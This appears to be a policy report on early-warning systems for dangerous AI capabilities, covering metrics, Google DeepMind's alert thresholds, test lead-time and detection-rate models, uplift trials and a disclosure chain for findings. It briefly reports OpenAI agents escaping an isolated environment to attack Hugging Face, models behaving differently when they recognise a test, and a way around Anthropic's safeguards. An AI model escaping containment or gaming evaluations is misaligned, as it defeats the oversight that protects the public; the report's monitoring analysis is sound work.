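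Computing's share of a company's research spending is easy to calculate but can be misleading. If a company spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on the rest of its research, the share is 80%. If computing rises to $18 billion the next year and other spending doesn't change, the share rises to 90%. AI systems may have taken over researchers' work, or the company may just have paid for a much bigger training run. The number of human researchers is also hard to interpret because, as Chan and colleagues point out, researchers could become more valuable as automation advances. Their numbers might hold steady or grow until shortly before automation is complete. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For example, more AI involvement in major decisions would be much more worrying if defects in AI-generated work were also rising.

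Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how fast AI progresses through a series of research skills, from engineering to running experiments, then generating ideas, then setting strategy. In January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for generating ideas or setting strategy. Even good data might not settle how fast AI is progressing, because experts with different assumptions interpret the same results differently. IFP reports one such conflict from 2026, when Anthropic's own measurements suggested that progress had sped up with its Mythos models, while those of the independent research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

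### The gap between internal and public models

The gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one consists of the difference in ability and the time until the public has an equally capable model. Toner and colleagues list this gap among the indicators that would be easiest to collect, since a company already knows both models' scores and release dates. Governments mostly have to ask companies for this information. A widening gap could mean that a company is keeping its best model private because it is so useful for research, or equally that the company is testing more carefully, so the figure needs an explanation.

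Mehta proposes a measure of how much harm an internal model could do if it behaved badly, called effective compute-at-risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

A model's score is C × A × R, where C is the computing power used in training, adjusted for efficiency, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach into other systems. A and R are each on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with an autonomy of 0.8 scores 0.4C in wide public use with a reach of 0.5. In a sealed test environment with a reach of 0.01, the same model scores 0.008C, which is fifty times lower.

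The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 would have scored low just before they broke out, because they were in a supposedly isolated environment. Mehta partly addresses this problem by setting a minimum value of R for highly capable models and recalculating whenever a model's reach changes. But recalculating after an escape depends on noticing it, and OpenAI took days to recognise the attackers as its own agents.

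### Incidents and near misses

Incidents come late, but they can prove that a model has a dangerous capability, which tests can only suggest. Near misses, such as sabotage that a monitor blocks, provide some of the same evidence before anyone is harmed. Chan and colleagues would have companies record what the model attempted, how much autonomy it had, how staff noticed, how bad the damage was or could have been, and whether the model seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. Mehta adds insider threats and thefts of models, which deserve an alert even if the model itself did nothing harmful.

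Companies hold most of these records, and victims and government testers hold others. IFP notes that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that reports of AI incidents were increasing, while developers' transparency about their large general-purpose models declined in 2025.

The number of recorded incidents can rise even if models are not becoming more dangerous. If a company logs 10 incidents in a million hours of agent activity, and then 20 in four million, the count has doubled but the rate has halved. Better monitoring also finds incidents that would previously have gone unrecorded. A model that hides its misbehaviour, on the other hand, lowers the count. An office would need to know how much the models were used and how incidents were detected, as well as the total.

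### Attempted misuse

*Signals in the Noise* lists extremists' attempts to get help from AI and patterns of access to critical infrastructure as monitoring targets. A developer can see when someone asks its model for help with an attack, and an intelligence agency may know who that person is. This evidence concerns people's intentions, which capability tests don't measure. If several accounts start asking how to access the controls of water pumps, the office has a reason to speed up the repair even if the model refused every request.

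Each developer sees only its own service. An attacker could take one part of a task to one company's model and the next part to another's, so that neither request looked alarming. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own machines, the model's developer has no record of it. Monitoring also produces false alarms, because a utility's security team may ask the same questions as an intruder. A fall in suspicious requests might mean that attackers have lost interest, or that they have moved to models that nobody monitors.

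### Foreign and open-weight models

Governments can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, and the results show which abilities have already spread beyond any company's control. These tests therefore give late warning of what is possible, but they help measure how long a developer's lead lasts. Caputo gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which replicated OpenAI's o1 reasoning model within a few months although little was public about how o1 worked. Testing a model as originally released can understate the danger, since other people may add tools, train it further or remove its safeguards.

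*The Closing Window* recommends that governments track foreign AI progress, partly to notice when a rival is approaching dangerous capabilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says this should be fairly easy for models in use, because investigators can talk to the models and look at their economic effects. Governments would have to learn about secret projects through spies, leaks, whistleblowers or interviews by international inspectors. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists espionage as one way to monitor developers without tracking their chips.

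Under the approach IFP describes, American intelligence agencies would collect information on China's regulators, laboratory executives, leading researchers, company computer systems and semiconductor industry. Analysts from several agencies would work in a single organisation with access to all the raw intelligence, so that they could warn leaders when Chinese development posed an imminent risk. This could reveal internal models that no public test would, but human sources may be wrong or out of date, and officials cannot easily check them. Anyone can check published scores, but these cover only the models a company chooses to publish.

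### What a central office could see

Mehta's proposal borrows from banking. Before the 2008 crisis, regulators checked banks one at a time and had few tools for risks building up across all of them. An AI office that received reports in a common format could look for similar risks across AI developers that no developer could see alone, such as the same method of defeating safeguards working at two companies, or several developers crossing the same danger level within one quarter.

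Several developers crossing a level in the same quarter is weak evidence of a common cause. Suppose that six developers will all cross a level during a year, each equally likely to do so in any quarter. By chance alone, at least three would cross in the same quarter about 65% of the time. The cluster still matters in practice, because restricting one company's model would no longer contain the ability. To find out why it happened, the office could examine the links that Mehta lists, including shared training data, cloud providers, software tools and tests, and staff who move between companies. If the test questions had leaked into every developer's training data, the apparent surge would be a false alarm. The office could check for this by testing the models on new questions.

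Mehta also proposes publishing a Capability Surge Index, which would combine recent growth in ECAR at the largest developers with threshold crossings and benchmark trends. The office would have to respond to the index publicly but would keep the final decision, much as bank regulators do with a standard measure of excess lending. None of this exists yet. Mehta concedes that banking needed decades of reporting before regulators could measure the links between institutions, and that exercises would still have to test whether the office's position gives it a better view.

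### What should not be collected

The office could do its work without holding models' parameters or users' conversations. Mehta would exclude both from reports, along with commercially sensitive details, and ask for evidence of models' capabilities and the state of a company's security. A government store of parameters would give thieves a second place to steal them. Testers sometimes need deep access to a model, as the weighting in Mehta's testing formula implies, but they can get it on the company's premises. IFP's proposal to station CAISI staff inside the companies would make that easier.

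There is more reason to collect user data, because attempted misuse is hard to study without them. But a developer can report that forty accounts sought help with a certain attack, and describe the method, without handing over the conversations. Investigators who need to identify someone can use the legal powers they already have for other crimes. Employees also have a claim to privacy. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the concerns raised by one of their metrics, which relies on software that classifies what is on researchers' screens. An early warning office could answer most of its questions with totals for a whole team.

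Commercial details are harder to exclude. IFP wants breakdowns of how each company uses its computing power and what data it trains on, which come close to what Mehta would leave out. It argues that rivals already understand most of the general science and that the public interest outweighs the need to keep the rest secret. Industry-wide totals are a possible compromise, but with only a handful of leading developers, a total could hide a sudden acceleration in one company's research. The office therefore probably needs a few figures from each company in confidence, and can publish the totals.

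Mehta also considers how a hostile government might abuse the system, such as by spying on companies under the pretext of safety, forcing them to build secret access into their models or punishing those out of political favour. Mehta's proposed safeguards include a legal limit on how officials may use the data, penalties for breaking it, outside oversight and an expiry date unless legislators renew the scheme. They should be in place from the start, even in a voluntary pilot, because a later government could inherit the reporting channel. Collecting less data would also limit what that government could misuse.

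### Ranking the signals

The ranking below is an editorial judgement and does not come from the works named above. In each column, 1 is best. Earliness means how much notice a signal gives before harm occurs, reliability means how firmly it establishes a dangerous capability, and availability means how much of it governments can obtain today without new laws. Foreign and open-weight models rank first for availability because of the open ones, and secret foreign projects would rank last.

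| Family of signals | Earliness | Reliability | Availability to governments today | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and spending | 1 | 6 | 2 | Does not identify which abilities will result |
| Automation of AI research | 2 | 7 | 7 | Experts disagree about what the figures imply |
| Capability tests | 3 | 2 | 3 | Low scores may reflect weak testing |
| Gap between internal and public models | 4 | 4 | 6 | Caution and secrecy both widen it |
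| Attempted misuse | 5 | 5 | 5 | Misses users of open-weight models |
| Foreign and open-weight models | 6 | 3 | 1 | Secret projects stay hidden |
| Incidents and near misses | 7 | 1 | 4 | Often arrives after the first harm |

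## How reliably can tests give warning in time?

Capability tests can give a government months of notice if testers set the alert threshold well below the danger threshold, repeat the tests often and bring out most of what a model can do. Google DeepMind's public record is a useful example, because the company has planned such tests since 2024 and has reported which of its models triggered an alert.

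### Alert thresholds at Google DeepMind

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, defined several danger thresholds, which the company calls "critical capability levels". A model would reach one of them if it could fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly protected organisations. The company planned to run "early warning evaluations", with a pass mark set to flag models that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

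Under the plan, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines model size, training data, computing power and better methods. It would also test them after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main training run. For its safety buffer, it wanted tests that it was confident a model would pass at least one such step before reaching the critical level. If a model passed before the right safeguards were ready, the company would pause the model's development or release, or take other measures such as more precise testing.

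In February 2025, Google DeepMind began calling the pass mark an "alert threshold". Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases the timing of tests on events. Staff do a full assessment before they first release a new leading model outside the company. They repeat it for a much more capable later version if the improvement could undermine the case that the model is safe enough. Employees may therefore already be using a new model before it is fully assessed.

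An alert threshold can now rest on expert opinion and other information as well as test scores. When a model reaches it, staff estimate how far the model is from the critical level and plan a response, which usually includes more safeguards. If they decide the model is still far from that level, they can instead change the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the old threshold was too cautious, but it also lets a company end an alert by changing the threshold that triggered it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes a similar point about companies' policies in general, that outsiders cannot easily tell a justified revision from a weaker commitment unless the company lists and explains its changes.

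According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but the company concluded that they were below the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* records another cyber alert for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In October 2026, Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. The blogger Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the report's finding that "we cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the critical level for cyberattacks, where "unmitigated" means without safeguards.

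The first alert therefore came at least eleven months before the company thought a model might be close to the critical level. An alert threshold should give this kind of advance warning, but the evidence has weaknesses. Google DeepMind ran and interpreted the tests itself, and it changed the critical level in the meantime. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained that the company had narrowed its definitions to focus on the most critical threats.

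The Gemini 3 Pro results also show that a test may reveal little about how far a model is from a dangerous capability. The model solved eleven of the twelve hard challenges in the company's original cyber test, but none of the thirteen in a newer version from start to finish. A government would have learned that the model's ability lay between the difficulty levels of the two tests, but not how soon the next model might start solving the newer challenges.

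Google DeepMind's biology alert was harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the company needed further analysis to rule out that it had also reached the critical level. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on questions about DNA cloning and showed no significant change on virology troubleshooting. Google DeepMind said the revised framework was better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be true, but outsiders would see the alert stop even though those scores had not fallen. After a change like this, a government could ask for the new model's results under both the old and new rules.

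Some of the uncertainty comes from vague definitions of the critical levels. For cyberattacks, the level is "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found such language throughout the industry, and all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes setting and evaluating cyber thresholds as challenging. Unless a critical level can be quantified, nobody can check that the alert threshold is far enough below it.

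In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but less extreme. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these lead to a proportionate assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. The tracked levels may prompt earlier action, but each is also a danger threshold, only lower, so the company still needs advance notice that a model is approaching it.

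### How much notice does a threshold buy?

The lead time depends partly on how far the alert threshold is below the danger threshold and on how much of a model's ability the tests bring out. Suppose, as an illustration, that testers measure a model's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, in hours of work for a human expert. They set the danger threshold at 32 hours and the alert threshold at four, so a model's ability has to double three times to get from one to the other. If the tests bring out only half of the model's ability, a model that scores four hours can really manage eight, and its ability has to double only twice to reach 32.

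Some of the time those two doublings take is lost. In the worst case, the model crosses the alert threshold just after a round of tests, so nobody notices until the next one. The result then has to reach someone who can act. The guaranteed lead time is what remains:

W = d × log₂(k/u) − i − r

Here, W is the lead time in months, d is the time ability takes to double, k is the danger threshold divided by the alert threshold, and u is the factor by which the tests understate ability. The interval between tests is i, and the reporting delay is r. The logarithm is the number of doublings left before ability reaches the danger threshold when the alarm goes off. In the example, k/u is 8/2, or 4, so two doublings are left.

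The table uses two doubling times from UK AISI, which first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, then revised this to 4.7 months (see *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). Later models exceeded both trends, so even the figures based on 4.7 months may be too generous.

| Case | d (months) | k | u | i (months) | r (months) | Lead time W (months) |
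|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | 8 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 12.0 |
| Faster progress | 4.7 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5.4 |
| Faster progress, monthly tests | 4.7 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7.4 |
| Faster progress, weaker elicitation | 4.7 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Faster progress, higher alert threshold | 4.7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −4.0 |

When the doubling time falls by about 40%, from 8 months to 4.7, the lead time falls by more than half, from a year to 5.4 months. It falls faster than the doubling time because testing and reporting still take four months. If water utilities need four months to install a repair, they would still have about six weeks to spare. To restore a full year's notice, testers would have to set the alert threshold about 21 times below the danger threshold instead of eight. Alerts at that level would often concern models that were nowhere near dangerous.

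Elicitation matters more than frequent testing in this example. Moving from quarterly to monthly tests adds two months of warning, whereas testers who miss three quarters of a model's ability instead of half lose 4.7 months. In the last row, elicitation is so poor that the model reaches the danger threshold just as its score reaches the alert threshold, and the warning comes four months later.

Testers cannot measure u directly, because they would need to know the full ability they failed to bring out. They can reduce it by giving the model better tools and more computing power. Google DeepMind tries to do this, but accepts that outsiders may work much harder than its own testers to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. It does not expect any outside group to put in much more effort than it does on AI research, where it can also look at how much its models speed up its own work. A company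 therefore has more reason to trust its measurements of research ability than of hacking ability, since attackers have an incentive to get more out of the model than the test did.

The lead time is guaranteed only if ability grows steadily and u is no larger than assumed. In the example, a model more than four times as capable as its predecessor could pass both thresholds at once. Google DeepMind's original sixfold steps were meant to address this problem, since testing during training can divide a large jump into smaller ones.

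Faster releases can help or hinder timely warning. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after making Gemini 4 Argon widely available. If testers fully assess every such model, the interval between assessments becomes very short. But if a full assessment takes longer than two weeks, they have to rely on quicker tests or on the previous model's results, and either makes it easier to underestimate the new model.

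### When models outgrow the tests

The formula also assumes that testers can measure ability all the way up to the danger threshold. METR's "time horizon" is the best-known example of a measure that is now too limited for the most capable models. It estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its later Claude Opus 4.5. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, managed at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything beyond that.

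A score of "at least 16 hours" is a problem for an early warning system because the true figure could be 17 hours or 60. If the danger threshold is 64 hours and ability doubles every 4.7 months, a model at 17 hours would be about nine months from the threshold, while one at 60 hours would be about two weeks away.

METR can write longer tasks, but they are slow to prepare. One person's attempt at a 64-hour task takes eight working days, and a reliable estimate of its length needs several people. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, extending the limit from 16 hours to 64 postpones the problem by only 9.4 months. METR's measure covers software work in general, so a model with a long time horizon may still be unable to carry out a serious cyberattack.

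UK AISI tests that more directly with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which an AI agent has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. One range imitates a company's network, and the attack on it has 32 steps. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

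Counting steps gave UK AISI earlier warning than a pass-or-fail test would have, because every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero on such a test. But the step counts still gave little time, since the first complete attack came only about two months after the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

The ranges also give a rare estimate of how much a limited test can understate a model's ability. The averages of 1.7 and 9.8 came from runs of 10 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by as much as 59%. This took no special skill from the person running the model, so an attacker with a larger budget could do the same. However, the simulated company had no security staff fighting back, so a complete attack there does not prove that the model could break into a well-defended network.

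### When tests miss what is there

So far, u has stood for tests that understate ability by a fixed amount, but chance also affects whether a test detects a particular ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modelled this mathematically in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They put all dangers on a single scale from 0 to 10, on which more capable AI systems reach higher levels. At each level, the tests have a sensitivity, which is the rate at which they detect that a system has reached that level. The testers estimate the danger as the highest level that any test has detected.

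Bova and colleagues assume that there are no false alarms, since a test for a danger beyond the system's true level always comes back negative. The estimate can therefore be too low but never too high. If the sensitivity is a constant s, and the system is a distance x past the danger threshold, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is:

P(miss) = e^(−s × x)

If the sensitivity s is 0.5, a system five levels past the threshold has about an 8% chance of having gone undetected. If s is 2, the chance is well below 1%. If sensitivity varies between levels, testers add up the values for all the levels between the threshold and the system's true ability. Tests for dangers below the threshold don't help detect the crossing, however good they are.

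The researchers compared a stronger and a weaker set of tests, using numbers chosen for illustration. They set the danger threshold at level 5 and assumed that the system's danger rose by one level per time step.

| Pattern of testing | Stronger tests: chance of missing the crossing | Stronger tests: average delay in steps | Weaker tests: chance of missing the crossing | Weaker tests: average delay in steps |
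|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally sensitive at every level | Negligible | 0.5 | Just under 10% | 1.5 |
| Sensitivity drops sharply above level 6 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 | About 40% | 1.27 |
| Same drop, but the danger threshold lies above it | Over 80% | About 1 | Over 80% | About 1 |

The weaker tests' average delay falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 even as they become much worse at detecting danger, because the average covers only the crossings that testers eventually notice. An office that judged its tests by how promptly they raised alarms would think they had improved, although they now missed four crossings in ten.

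Putting all the effort into testing the most dangerous levels can delay warning. When Bova and colleagues reversed the pattern, so that testing was weak up to level 6 and strong beyond it, a high sensitivity could still make eventual detection likely. But the stronger tests detected the crossing about one step later than when they covered every level. Until then, the estimate of danger fell further and further behind the true level, so officials would have had little sign that a threshold was near.

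Concentrating on dangers just beyond the current models can let errors build up. Testers decide what to look for next based on their last estimate, so if that was too low, the next tests will aim too low as well. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers. They also argue for starting early. An office that delays has less time to build the same tests and less data on how fast the danger is growing, which it needs to decide where to aim them.

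Competition makes timely warning harder. Developers racing to release a product have reason to keep testing short. Bova and colleagues simulated what would happen if investment in new tests fell as this pressure grew. The early tests worked well until AI systems outgrew them, and the error then rose sharply just past the danger threshold. By then, people might be confident that they understood the danger. Bova and colleagues also describe developers who explain away an early alarm to meet a deadline, or who report a model's risk only after adding safeguards. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

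The policy lessons depend on how good the testing has been. If new models appear safe but few people have tested them, Bova and colleagues would assume that the risk has been underestimated and pay for more testing. If danger is rising slowly and steadily, they would have testers write down in advance which results would show that their estimates were too low. If models have repeatedly turned out more dangerous than they seemed at release, and the next ones will soon approach a threshold, a cautious government could require developers to scale up their systems in smaller steps.

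None of the percentages in this model apply to real tests. When Bova and colleagues looked at evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, they could not readily work out the tests' sensitivity, and they expected their own assumptions to fail in practice. For instance, dangers do not lie on one scale, since an AI model may be excellent at hacking and poor at biology. The general conclusions are more reliable. Whatever the exact numbers, tests have to cover the levels above an alert threshold as well as those just below it, or an AI model can pass through those levels unnoticed.

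### From written answers to laboratory work

In biology, a model can do very well on tests without making anyone more dangerous. Google DeepMind says the knowledge in its multiple-choice questions is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. It also acknowledges that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words. Researchers have therefore tried to measure uplift directly.

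*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports an early test by OpenAI of whether GPT-4 helped people answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is far weaker than current models and the participants did no laboratory work.

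*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the full results of the laboratory trial mentioned earlier, in which AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks that together resembled the process of reconstructing a virus. The main measure was how many people completed the core series of tasks. About four people (5.2%) did so in the group with AI models, compared with about five (6.6%) in the group with only the internet.

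Both groups had so few successes that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect on that measure. The results for individual tasks were more informative. The AI group had the higher success rate in four out of five, and the researchers estimated from the pooled results that AI multiplied success in a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data were consistent with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

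The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence against a smaller effect. It does not show what such models could do for people with laboratory skills. Outside testers who examined Gemini 3 Pro for Google DeepMind found that it might save time for technically trained users, while less trained users gained little and were sometimes worse off. An alert threshold based on novices' results could therefore miss the people who benefit first.

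Laboratory trials are also too slow to serve as the alarm. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial finished in August 2025, and the results came out the following February. Including three months of laboratory work, the trial took about nine months from start to publication. That is almost as long as the 9.4 months between alert and danger in the earlier example with a 4.7-month doubling time.

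Researchers can help tests give earlier warning by sharing preliminary results. Google DeepMind used preliminary findings from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, although the trial had tested the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. An early warning office could use such trials to learn how much a model with a given score on a written test helps people do practical work. It could then run the written test on each new model, though the relationship between scores and practical help may change as models get better at explaining such work.

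### False alarms and misses

A test can mislead officials by raising a false alarm about a harmless model or by missing a dangerous one. Even a fairly accurate test will mostly raise false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 5% of models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
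|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not dangerous | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are true, or about 30%. The test is still useful, because an alarm raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 30%, while the absence of one lowers it to about 1%. An actual office would have far fewer than 1,000 leading models to test, so it would see only a handful of alarms and might take years to learn its own error rates.

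To make alarms more trustworthy in this example, testers should flag fewer harmless models. If the test caught every dangerous model but still flagged 10% of harmless ones, about 34% of alarms would be true. If it still caught only 80% of dangerous models but flagged just 2% of harmless ones, about 68% would be true.

A follow-up test is one way to do this. If testers give the 135 flagged models a second test with the same error rates, it flags 32 of the 40 dangerous ones and about 10 of the 95 harmless ones. About 77% of the remaining alarms are then true, but the office now misses 18 dangerous models instead of 10. It could reduce that number by testing models further after a negative second result instead of clearing them.

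This calculation works only if the two tests' errors are independent. If both use questions that have leaked into the models' training data, they will tend to raise the same false alarms. If both give the model too little time, they will miss the same abilities. A second test should differ from the first in more than its questions, for instance by using different testers and a larger computing budget.

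The share of true alarms also depends on how common dangerous models are. If 20% of models were dangerous instead of 5%, about two thirds of the original test's alarms would be true. As models become more capable, officials who learned to ignore a test after years of false alarms could be ignoring it just as its alarms become reliable.

An alert threshold is meant to be crossed before a model becomes dangerous, so an alert about a model that is not yet dangerous is not a false alarm. Google DeepMind's cyber alerts in 2025 were early alerts of this kind. The errors would be to flag a model below the threshold or to miss one above it. To keep a record of its accuracy, an office would have to state which threshold each alarm referred to.

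Some companies accept more false alarms to avoid misses. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* reports that the company treated the product as having "High" biological and chemical capability, and turned on the matching safeguards, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google DeepMind similarly adds safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level. A developer can make that choice about its own product at moderate cost. That choice is harder for a government, which would be asking utilities, software firms and hospitals to spend money on a danger that, in the example above, is real less than a third of the time.

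## How would a finding travel from a laboratory to people who can act?

Once the testers in the pump case have counted eighteen flaws, they know something that the pump firm, the utilities and the government do not. O'Brien and colleagues proposed that finders, coordinators and defenders pass such information to the people who need it, and Mehta's later proposal builds on these roles.

The design copies coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a practice from the software industry. A researcher tells a program's maker about a flaw privately, and they publish the details once users can install a fix. If the flaw affects many products or the maker doesn't reply, a neutral coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can step in. Deadlines stop makers from delaying forever. The CERT centre normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists.

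### From finder to defender

Many of the people who find a dangerous capability would work for the developer. Others would be government testers, contracted evaluators such as METR, or independent researchers who discover something in a model already on sale. An outsider would tell both the developer and the coordinator. In their memo on the same design, Kraprayoon and colleagues propose compulsory reporting for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Officials could lower that threshold to 10²⁵ if better methods let developers do more with less computing power, or raise it to 10²⁷ if society had adapted. Anyone else could report voluntarily.

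The developer's report in the pump case would name the company and the model. It would list every test of dual-use capabilities that staff ran during training and before release, with the results, the amount of testing and the people involved. Because the list has to be complete, the company could not report the count of eighteen flaws and leave out a worse result in biology. The report would also cover the company's safeguards, its emergency plans, and the amount, type and location of the computing power behind the model.

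The report would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods. Rivals or spies could use these to build a similar model, and the coordinator doesn't need them to sort the report. O'Brien and colleagues want penalties for missing or inaccurate reports and a way to check that a report is complete, though they do not work out how to check this.

The coordinator's staff first confirm what kind of danger the report concerns, then decide how urgent it is. To judge urgency, O'Brien and colleagues would adapt a method that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses for software flaws. Staff would consider factors such as how easily attackers could automate an attack and how much the public would suffer, then choose one of four decisions, from "Track" to "Act". O'Brien and colleagues prefer this to a severity score from 1 to 10, which can miss how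 widespread a flaw is. Officials would still have to agree on what the words mean, because one might take a "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

By one estimate, the coordinator would receive between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies that test their models about once a quarter. If each company reported separately on six kinds of danger, the companies would send 120 to 240 reports a year, and whistleblowers and independent researchers would add more. The total could rise quickly if companies reported trivial results to avoid punishment for staying silent. The coordinator could give trusted evaluators an electronic signature that moves their reports to the front of the queue.

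The coordinator then sends each serious report to a standing group of defenders, made up of government agencies, companies and civil society organisations. Every member receives it at once and already knows whom to work with. O’Brien and colleagues suggested a lead agency for each group.

| Danger | Suggested lead |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | CISA |
| Biological weapons | Department of Health and Human Services |
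| Chemical weapons | Department of Homeland Security |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration |
| Deception, persuasion and political manipulation | CISA |
| Models acting autonomously | A team inside the coordinator's own office |

As the last row shows, no existing agency has the job of dealing with a model that copies itself or acquires money. If a danger threatened hundreds of lives, the group would refer it to the president and the National Security Council.

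In the pump case, CISA's group would confirm the result, warn the pump firm, and arrange for the developer to use the same model to search other infrastructure software. O'Brien and colleagues want defenders to have as much time as possible before the public learns of it, but they set no equivalent of the 45-day deadline. They do want the law to set deadlines for developers' reports, and point to cybersecurity rules that give infrastructure operators 72 hours to report an incident and federal agencies one hour.

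### A capability is not a bug

The pump firm can fix the flaw for every utility that installs a new version of its program, but the AI developer has no equivalent fix for its model's skill at finding flaws. Training the skill away would also take it from defenders who could use it to find flaws first, and it would leave rivals' models unchanged.

Most of the repair work therefore falls to organisations that did not build the model. One capability may expose a flaw in the pump software today and hundreds in other programs next month. Ordinary disclosure can handle each flaw if the software makers can keep up. Under an executive order of June 2026, the US Treasury will lead a clearinghouse that works with AI companies and infrastructure operators to scan software, confirm flaws and decide which patches should go out first, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in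 the US government?*. The clearinghouse would help with the flaws a model finds, but somebody still has to report that such a model exists.

A biological threat can't be patched like a software flaw. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a design tool that becomes good at proposing viable viruses, and academic testers discover this before its release. Forecasts suggest that many other groups could build a similar tool within six to twelve months. Companies that make DNA to order usually screen requests by comparing them with known dangerous sequences, but the tool can design dangerous proteins with unfamiliar sequences. Defenders have to invent new screening methods, limit who may use the tool and start work on vaccines. None of these measures removes the danger, and some may take longer than six to twelve months.

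Checking the report can also be legally risky. Testers who want to prove that a model has designed a working illegal substance might have to make it, which could be a crime. If a model works out classified nuclear information, the person who prompted it could be prosecuted.

There is also a natural time to publish a software flaw, when most users have installed the fix. Dangerous capabilities lack an equivalent, because defenders may never finish protecting against them and other developers will eventually build models that have them. A workable rule would be to publish a general account of a finding once the most exposed organisations are protected, or shortly before outsiders get a comparable model, whichever comes first. Without a rule like this, officials could keep a finding secret long after secrecy had stopped helping anyone.

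### A classified alternative

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where companies and intelligence agencies would exchange information over a classified channel. Rebecca Hersman used to direct the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works on weapons of mass destruction. Her proposal responds to a dispute in June 2026. On June 12, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic disputed the order, saying that the trigger was a narrow way around its safeguards, and restored access on June 30 after an agreement. Hersman compares the episode to a pickup game, in which both sides invented the rules as they went because they had no shared facts or settled procedure.

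Companies and the agencies would share information with each other. Companies would send capability findings, high-risk prompts and answers, patterns of suspicious behaviour and evidence that foreign actors were targeting them, but not proprietary information or logs that identify users. The agencies would tell companies what hostile groups are trying to do, so that developers could design tests and safeguards around real threats. The centre's staff would combine both sets of information, test models using classified information, and advise on whether some dual-use data are too dangerous to publish.

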